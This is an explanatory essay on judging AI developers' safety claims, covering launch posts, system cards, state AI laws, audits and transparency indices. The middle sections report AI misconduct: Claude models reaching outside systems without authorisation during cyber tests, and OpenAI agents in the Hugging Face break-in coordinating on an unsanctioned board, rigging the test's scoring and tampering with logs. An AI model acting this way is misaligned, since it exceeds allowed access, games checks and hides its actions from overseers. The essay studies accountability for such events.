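A post also deserves weight when the company admits something against its interest. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.3-Codex said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions anyway. OpenAI also delayed full access for developers, which cost it some business. But the admission partly serves OpenAI's interest, because a model that might be dangerous also sounds powerful. An admission with no such advantage deserves more weight, such as OpenAI's disclosure of a decline in how easily it could monitor Astra's reasoning.

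A launch post can also lead readers to a better source. Anthropic's post for Fable 5 cited the section of the system card with the full alignment results, so a reader could check whether the post's short summary was fair. Readers who want to use the finding as evidence should cite the card.

A company's post may contain claims specific enough to check. For example, customers would notice if a price or release date were wrong. A benchmark score is also useful if the company gives enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.

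### Executives' posts and interviews

Executives tend to simplify their companies' findings. In an interview, Altman called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model ever", without the comparison or the caveat that OpenAI gave in its safety documents. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI also discussed the limits of its alignment tests, including evaluation awareness, where a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

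Altman's post on X about GPT-5.3-Codex was more informative. According to Goldman, he wrote that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework". This identifies the model, the risk and the framework, and a reader could check it against earlier system cards. But "hits" is too definite, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out a High rating. The post is good evidence of the rating, but a reader needs the system card to learn the reasons behind it.

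Franzen reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Researchers could try to test whether Astra meets that definition, but they could not test whether an "era" has begun.

Executives can face legal consequences for specific statements, even informal ones. In August 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC accused him of misleading investors, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, though a jury in a separate shareholder lawsuit found him not liable in 2023. Anthropic has been a listed company since November, which gives its executives more reason to be careful about what they post.

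### Content and accountability matter more than the label

A reader should ask what a text states and what would happen to the company if those statements were false. By this standard, some blog posts are records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

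Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It admits that this search missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

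The post has a clear scope, a process that others can criticise, and outcomes that include a mistake by the company. Anthropic had also notified the affected organisations, which could object publicly if the account was wrong. But Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models, and the phrase "similar or worse severity" doesn't show how many less severe incidents it found. Anthropic also doesn't identify who decided how far to extend the search. The post is still much better evidence of conduct than most launch announcements.

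System cards can also contain marketing. On the first page of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". That claim deserves no more attention than it would in an advertisement, but the card's test results and increased estimate of catastrophic risk deserve serious attention.

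## Do legal duties and outside checks make a developer's own documents more reliable?

Until 2026, American law largely left developers free to decide whether and when to publish safety frameworks and system cards. California now requires some of these documents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 2027. The European Union has a voluntary code that helps developers comply with its AI Act. Rules like these make documents more reliable mainly where someone outside the company can discover a false or missing statement and penalize the developer for it.

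### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws. The law covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

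A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, security and the company's own use of its models. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

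A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

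Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but other documents go only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries or the incident reports. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines and anonymises the details of incidents.

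Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator may therefore be able to obtain the redacted passages.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban could apply to a launch post or an interview, because it is not limited to the required documents. It does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

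A large developer that violates these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they also must publish reports and disclose incidents.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share much of their wording with SB 53. Both states shorten the deadline for incident reports, and Illinois adds an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the audit has no equivalent in California or New York.

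The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The table shows who sees each document.

| Item | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
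| Start | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | In use since 2025; voluntary |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, from 2028 | AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Report at release | Public | Public, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
| Risks from internal use | Officials only, normally every three months | Officials only, normally every three months | No separate summary |
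| Serious incidents | Officials only, within 72 hours | Officials only, within 72 hours | Officials only, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Outside check | No audit | Annual audit from 2028; public gets a redacted report | Outside evaluation, with exceptions; results go to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

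Developers disclose more to the public under the American laws and more to the regulator under the European code. Anyone can read the transparency reports that California requires developers to post online, so Europeans may learn more about a model from its American report than from anything EU rules make public.

The 72-hour deadlines don't limit how long a developer can take to notice an incident. In both states that set them, the period starts when the developer determines or has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. In California, the reporting period starts on discovery. A developer with poor monitoring could take three months to notice an incident and still report it on time.

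### What a duty adds to a document

A fixed list of required disclosures makes omissions visible. Before SB 53, readers could conclude little from a system card that didn't mention outside evaluators, because the developer chose what to include. A large developer now has to state how far such evaluators were involved, even if they weren't involved at all. It must disclose a good deal about scope and process and some outcomes, but it doesn't have to name the person or committee that approved the release.

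SB 53's deadline makes it harder to delay a safety report as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, whatever it calls the release. A company might argue that an "experimental" release falls under the exception for models shared primarily for development or evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if anyone could open the model in a browser.

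The consequences of a false statement are harder to assess. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A lawsuit can also bring bad publicity and force a company to hand over internal records, which may deter it more than the fine. Those records matter because the law makes an exception for good faith. To decide whether a false statement was reasonable, a court would want to know what staff had written to each other before the company made it.

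Liability can also make documents less informative. A company that is afraid of being wrong may replace a specific claim with a vague one, or leave out anything the law doesn't require. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. The separate frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for California already promise less than their main ones.

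### Is SB 53 too weak?

Critics object first that companies write their own rules. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but it doesn't set a threshold or require outside assessment. A company could comply even if it set its thresholds so high that no model ever reached them. The company is also the first to interpret its rules, as OpenAI was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

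The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, and parts of it are unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework for AI oversight, predicts that the phrase will cause problems, citing a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

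An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The governor had vetoed a previous attempt by State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill that would be meaningful and that the governor would sign.

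Supporters of SB 53 reply that the law's purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they do and what they find, so that later laws can rest on better information. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes the law as a way to gather the information that future policy will need.

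The Carnegie report, published in November 2026, calls for California to build on the law by developing more capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. It also stresses that much depends on choices the state has yet to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be.

According to the report's footnotes, one of its writers now works at Anthropic, one of its advisers is at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, all after finishing their work on the report. These moves show that companies, regulators and independent researchers recruit from the same small pool of experts, but they don't discredit the report.

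The reply is fairly convincing for frameworks and transparency reports. When a company must publish its rules, critics can hold it to them, even if they are weak, and lawmakers can compare them with other companies' rules. The reply is less convincing for incidents, because a law can't produce evidence about events outside its definition of an incident, and the largest known failure of an AI developer's controls probably fell outside that definition.

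### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with their usual safety filters off. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing where it came from.

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model among those responsible. Because Hugging Face had already gone public, OpenAI's announcement is weaker evidence of candour. But only OpenAI could supply the most important fact, that its own models carried out the attack.

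Each company was also best placed to describe its own systems. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers' data. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement might wrongly conclude that no customer data was affected at either company.

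KQED reported that week that California law did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

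The break-in is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so only the clause about deception could apply. KQED's article omits that clause from its summary of the law and makes the exclusion for safety evaluations sound broader than it is. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and it is debatable whether that includes deceiving OpenAI. California would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI had a reasonable argument that the law required no report, but the matter was less clear than it seemed in July.

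The newer laws in New York and Illinois would not have settled the question, because they use the same four categories of incident, and a 72-hour deadline doesn't help if an incident falls outside them. KQED also contrasts the treatment of AI incidents with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to tell the public.

### What METR's investigation added

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and independent researchers published their own findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation and spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

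In his summary of the findings, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a general method of cheating on the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

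The investigation changed the explanation of the intrusion as well as its known scale. Hugging Face had concluded that the intruders were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, which could examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own records, and readers would have had little reason to accept it if OpenAI alone had reported it.

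OpenAI still influenced what the investigators could establish. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's copy of the report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. An investigation limited to 7 to 13 July would have missed OpenAI's decision on 27 June not to stop the test.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the main findings and what OpenAI had still not disclosed. METR called for fuller investigations of why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour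 changed. METR suggested that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. Its own August investigation fits this description.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served the company with a subpoena on the 30th and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

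According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents".

This is only an allegation, and OpenAI's written answers to the investigators would be much better evidence. They might show that the two numbers count different things, for example if the 80 include minor cases or several reports of one event. If the answers confirm the figure, they will be a credible admission against OpenAI's interest.

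An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He cited OpenAI's technical and independent reports as evidence of a transparent response, but didn't address the gap between 27 and 80. His reply shows how a company can use an outside investigation to support its reputation, even when the investigators covered only one incident.

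California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of its unfair-competition law, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would change OpenAI's practices. It did not need SB 53's definition of an incident to seek these remedies. If the complaint is accurate, a state investigation also uncovered information that had not been made public under any disclosure duty.

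### Evaluations and audits

In a pre-release evaluation, an outside group tests a model before customers get it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluation can show what a particular version did under particular conditions, but not what happens after release. It sometimes leads the developer to fix a fault before launch, but the evaluator usually has no power over the decision to release the model.

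Even a compulsory evaluation may leave the decision to release a model with the company. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

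An audit compares a company's conduct with a set of rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, presents the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and will have access to unredacted versions of the published documents. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. A reader could then learn whether a committee that exists on paper has the authority to do its job.

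But the developer will still have written most of the rules that the auditor checks. A company with a demanding framework could therefore fail an audit even though it behaves better than a company that easily passes with a weak one. A clean audit is evidence that a company kept its commitments, but readers still have to judge whether those commitments were adequate.

### What an audit card should contain

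Readers also need to know how far to trust documents written by outside evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 papers on evaluation and interviewed ten experts to work out what an evaluation report should include. It proposes that evaluators provide six kinds of information about the circumstances of a test, and explain their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

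To see how much of this information evaluators already provided, the researchers examined 20 reports on frontier models from October 2023 to February 2025. They scored each report separately on each kind of information, giving 2 points for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

| Information | What it covers | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
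| Evaluation scope | What the auditors tested, why, and when the results expire | 1.25 |
| Methodology | How the test worked and how to interpret its scores | 1.15 |
| Resource access | Access to the model, and available time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | Selection and payment of the auditors | 0.15 |
| Review mechanisms | Independent review, contact details and ways to correct errors | 1.10 |

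Evaluators described their tests much better than the conditions under which they ran them. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about how the auditors were selected or paid, and all three came from developers. The seven reports by outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the British government's AI institute) all scored zero on this point. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest overall score, but other Google documents scored less than half as much.

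These scores measure how fully the evaluators reported their work, not how well they did it. A report could earn full marks for review by explaining that nobody had reviewed it and justifying that decision. The outside evaluators may therefore have been independent, but readers could not tell. The sample is also old for this field. METR's August report identifies its investigators, the time they spent at OpenAI and the position on redactions, which is more than most earlier reports offered.

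Illinois will require part of this information. Auditors there will have to list the people involved, describe their methods and the information they reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest.

### Who chose, paid and edited the checker?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access or income has a reason to avoid offending it. Even if the evaluators are all honest, a developer that can choose among them may keep returning to whichever one tends to reach the conclusions most favorable to it, and the public will see only that the company uses outside experts.

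Illinois prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still selects the auditor and pays for the audit every year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired may hesitate to write a damning report. This pressure would be weaker if a state agency chose the auditor from an approved list and charged the developer for the work.

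A favourable finding is worth less when the evaluator had limited access. If someone tests a restricted model for two days and finds nothing wrong, there may still be a serious fault in the part they couldn't see. Limited access doesn't invalidate a fault they do find. In Illinois, a developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits may be justified for security, but they make it harder for an auditor to go back and check a detail.

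A developer's control over what is published can cancel the benefit of giving an auditor good access. An Illinois developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. State officials may request access, but the law entitles them only to a version with permitted redactions. An auditor could therefore describe a violation fully and accurately, and the developer could still remove the details needed to judge how serious it was. The developer must give the reasons for its redactions and keep an unredacted copy in case a court asks for it.

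At the front of its report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted no information that was important to the conclusions. Readers can't see what OpenAI removed, but METR's word is more reliable than OpenAI's own assurance because METR would damage its reputation by publishing a misleading report.

A commenter on the report's copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum, accused OpenAI, not METR, of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash, and control over what they publish. An investigator who depends on an invitation may have to choose between poor terms and no investigation, and the August report was clearly more useful than nothing.

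### Testimony from former staff

Former employees can provide information that the company has not approved for publication. They may know who objected to a release or which test the company dropped. They are also free of some of the pressure on outside evaluators, because they no longer need the company to give them access.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about having worked there on what would happen when models became good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. This is direct evidence that someone at the company had thought about the danger years before it materialised. It doesn't show whether managers took the work seriously or what they did about it. Herbert-Voss now runs a company that sells automated hacking tools for security testing, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

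In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A California State Assembly analysis of Wiener's earlier bill quotes the letter's claim that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter is good evidence of what its signatories believed after working inside the industry. But a reader would need names, dates and documents, rather than a general claim about incentives, to establish what a company did on a particular occasion.

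SB 53 protects some of the people who could supply evidence of a developer's practices. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

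However, SB 53's definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not mention contractors or former staff. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer who discovers by chance that a safety test was faked may fall outside this part of SB 53, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations.

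The public won't normally see these reports either. They are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general will release only anonymised and combined information about them to the legislature and governor. If a warning from inside a company leads to a lawsuit, its contents may become public as evidence. Until that happens, outsiders who compare a system card with what staff know will have to rely mostly on people willing to speak without the law's protection.

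## How much do transparency scores depend on which documents are admitted?

A transparency index lets people compare AI developers without reading a dozen 200-page system cards. Researchers write a list of questions, look for each company's answers in its documents, and add up the points. Their choice of which documents to count can change the scores considerably.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score. At about the same time, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave xAI roughly 80%, among the highest scores in that study.

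### What each assessment admits

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about the resources behind a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release. Wang and colleagues studied whether companies kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies. These efforts have a precedent in Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights.

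| Assessment | Evidence admitted | Who gathers it | Coverage and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, 2023 | Information that was already public | Researchers; companies could contest their scores | 10 developers, average 37 |
| Transparency Index, 2024 | Reports written for the index, including new information | Companies | 14 developers, average 58 |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | Submitted reports for 7 companies; official websites, code pages, papers and filings for 6 | Companies, researchers and an AI agent | 13 companies, average 40.69 |
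| White House study, 2025 | Only what companies published, press releases included; no leaks, news reports or outside analysis | Researchers | 16 companies, average 53% |
| AI Safety Index | Company documents, questionnaires and press reports | The institute; experts assign grades | Nine companies in summer 2026 |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Companies' published policies and reports | Researchers | Technology and telecommunications companies |
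| AI Transparency Atlas, 2025 | Public material that a search tool finds | Software; three language models vote on each item | 50 models |

Wang and colleagues excluded news reports partly for fairness, because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. Wan and colleagues also worried that media accounts could bias the results and might be inaccurate. The disadvantage is that a widely reported fact earns no points until the company confirms it. For example, the index's own scoring instructions include the Associated Press as a reported source of licensed data for OpenAI, but OpenAI still scored zero for its licensed data sources because it didn't disclose any.

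The AI Safety Index shows what press reports can add. Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition, but Krishan (2026) reports in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the experts criticised its "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran, a story The Washington Post published first. Scorers following the White House study's rules would have had to ignore that story. But journalists scrutinise famous companies more closely than obscure ones, and early reports can be wrong.

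Transparency scores also depend on when researchers stop collecting evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) used evidence collected up to 8 November, nine days before xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1.

### Did transparency really fall in 2025?

Between 2023 and 2024, the average score in the Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58. The researchers used the same 100 indicators in both years, but in 2024 they stopped relying on their own searches and asked companies to submit reports. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got about half of their points from new information. Some of the new information was easy to provide, such as several companies' explanations that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

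The public learned more, because the researchers published the reports. But companies disclosed much of this information only because the researchers had asked for it, so the higher average score on the index is weak evidence that companies had become more open in their ordinary documents.

In 2025 the average fell to 40.69. The two averages are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, 36 were made by modifying, splitting or merging older ones, and only 9 were unchanged. Some of the revised indicators became stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing a language model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other indicators became more lenient. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used, because a cloud provider holds the figures, can now earn the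 point by explaining this.

The set of companies also changed. The four that the index scored for the first time in 2025 averaged 21.5, while the five it no longer covered had averaged a little over 60, judging by the published scores. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49. Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The seven that submitted reports both times averaged 56 in 2024 and about 54 in 2025.

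The headline fall of 17 points therefore almost disappears when the companies and the method of reporting stay the same. Individual scores still changed substantially. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five companies declined, including Meta, which lost 29.

Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline because they don't depend on the average. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information in 2025. Meta described the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but didn't do so for Llama 4.

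The index appears to have no 2026 edition as of early December. Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2026, so a citation dated 2026 may refer to the 2025 scores.

### The advantage of answering the questions

In 2025, the seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. (The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic and Meta. Only the higher ones, 46 and 31, are consistent with the published average.)

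Wan and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to information that outsiders couldn't have found. For example, the index covers how a company organises the employees who build the model, which a company is unlikely to have published before being asked. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test this, the researchers compared scores on six indicators that depend on things public by nature, such as downloadable weights and terms of use. Companies that had submitted reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. Since this gap is much smaller than the one in the total scores, both explanations are probably partly right, although six indicators are not many.

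Companies could also improve their scores afterwards. The researchers sent all 13 companies their initial results and gave them a week to respond, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points, from about 31. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Most of these changes were responses to companies, but a few came from the researchers making their own scoring more consistent. A company with staff to spare for this correspondence has an advantage over an equally open company that does not respond.

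A company may benefit from refusing to take part, since having no score may be less embarrassing than having a low one. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six of the companies that didn't submit one, but not for the other ten, which included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so those ten have no score.

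IBM got 95 points, the highest score in the history of the index. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Only one other company disclosed what its model had cost. The researchers had given companies an example of a good answer to each question, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. The index could therefore reward skill at filling in forms as well as disclosing substantive information.

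### How reliable are the searches and the scores?

In 2025, two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Agreement in the White House study was 75.6%. This is less impressive than it looks, because each score is either 0 or 1, and two people awarding points at random, at the same average rates, would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies provide.

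Scorers who agree are interpreting the same evidence in the same way, but they may all have missed other evidence. Wan and colleagues could estimate how much they had missed because they also had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, could search only the companies' official sites. On average, it found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on 8 that the researchers had found. For five of the six companies, it added more than it missed.

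The agent was most useful for questions about how people use a model and how the company monitors it, whose answers tend to be scattered across many pages. The researchers did better on questions about data and computing power, which required close reading of a few long documents. The agent returned some material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check its findings. The final reports combined the results of both searches, and the researchers decided all the scores themselves.

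These results suggest that a search by people alone can easily miss documents. The 2023 edition relied on such searches, so it may have given some zeros because nobody found the relevant pages. Companies could contest their scores, which would have corrected some of these errors, but only for companies that replied.

### Two weaknesses of the White House study

Wang and colleagues divided eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

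Companies could earn points for commitments that didn't apply to them. The commitment on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score of the eight, 92.2%, but half of the companies got full marks on it because they didn't make models that produce sound or images.

This matters most for companies with low scores. Five companies scored 36.7%, or 11 points out of 30. If four of a company's 11 points were for watermarking that didn't apply to it, leaving out those indicators would reduce its score to 7 out of 26, or 27%. Ranking Digital Rights avoids this problem by excluding from a company's score any elements that don't apply to it.

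The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with the child protection organisations Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The researchers acknowledged that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but did not take the point away. They chose this approach because the commitment was too vague to establish how much a company had to do. The point is good evidence that Meta took a step to protect children, but not that its conduct as a whole protected them.

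### What a zero means

In the White House study, a zero means that the researchers found no public document sufficient to show that the company had met that part of a commitment. The company may still have met it, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct. For example, OpenAI got a zero on whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, but it may have had one and kept it private for security reasons.

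For many indicators in the Transparency Index, a zero can't mean that the thing doesn't exist. OpenAI got zeros for the size of its training data and for its provider of computing power, although it used data and computers to train its model. Other zeros are ambiguous. A company that gets no point for a whistleblower protection policy may have no such policy or may not have published it.

A company can also get a zero after answering the question. In its submitted report, OpenAI wrote that its data pipeline "includes rigorous filtering". Stanford CRFM awarded no point because this gave no substantive information about the processing. Some companies openly refuse to answer. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 indicators. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30, and sometimes gave specific reasons, such as the risk that figures on computing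 power would help others reverse-engineer its models. An open refusal scores zero, as silence does, but it is more informative because it shows that the company considered the question and decided not to answer.

A company can score a one even when it hasn't given readers the answer. For example, the index covers how companies pay and protect the people who produce their training data, and a company gets the point if it admits that it doesn't know.

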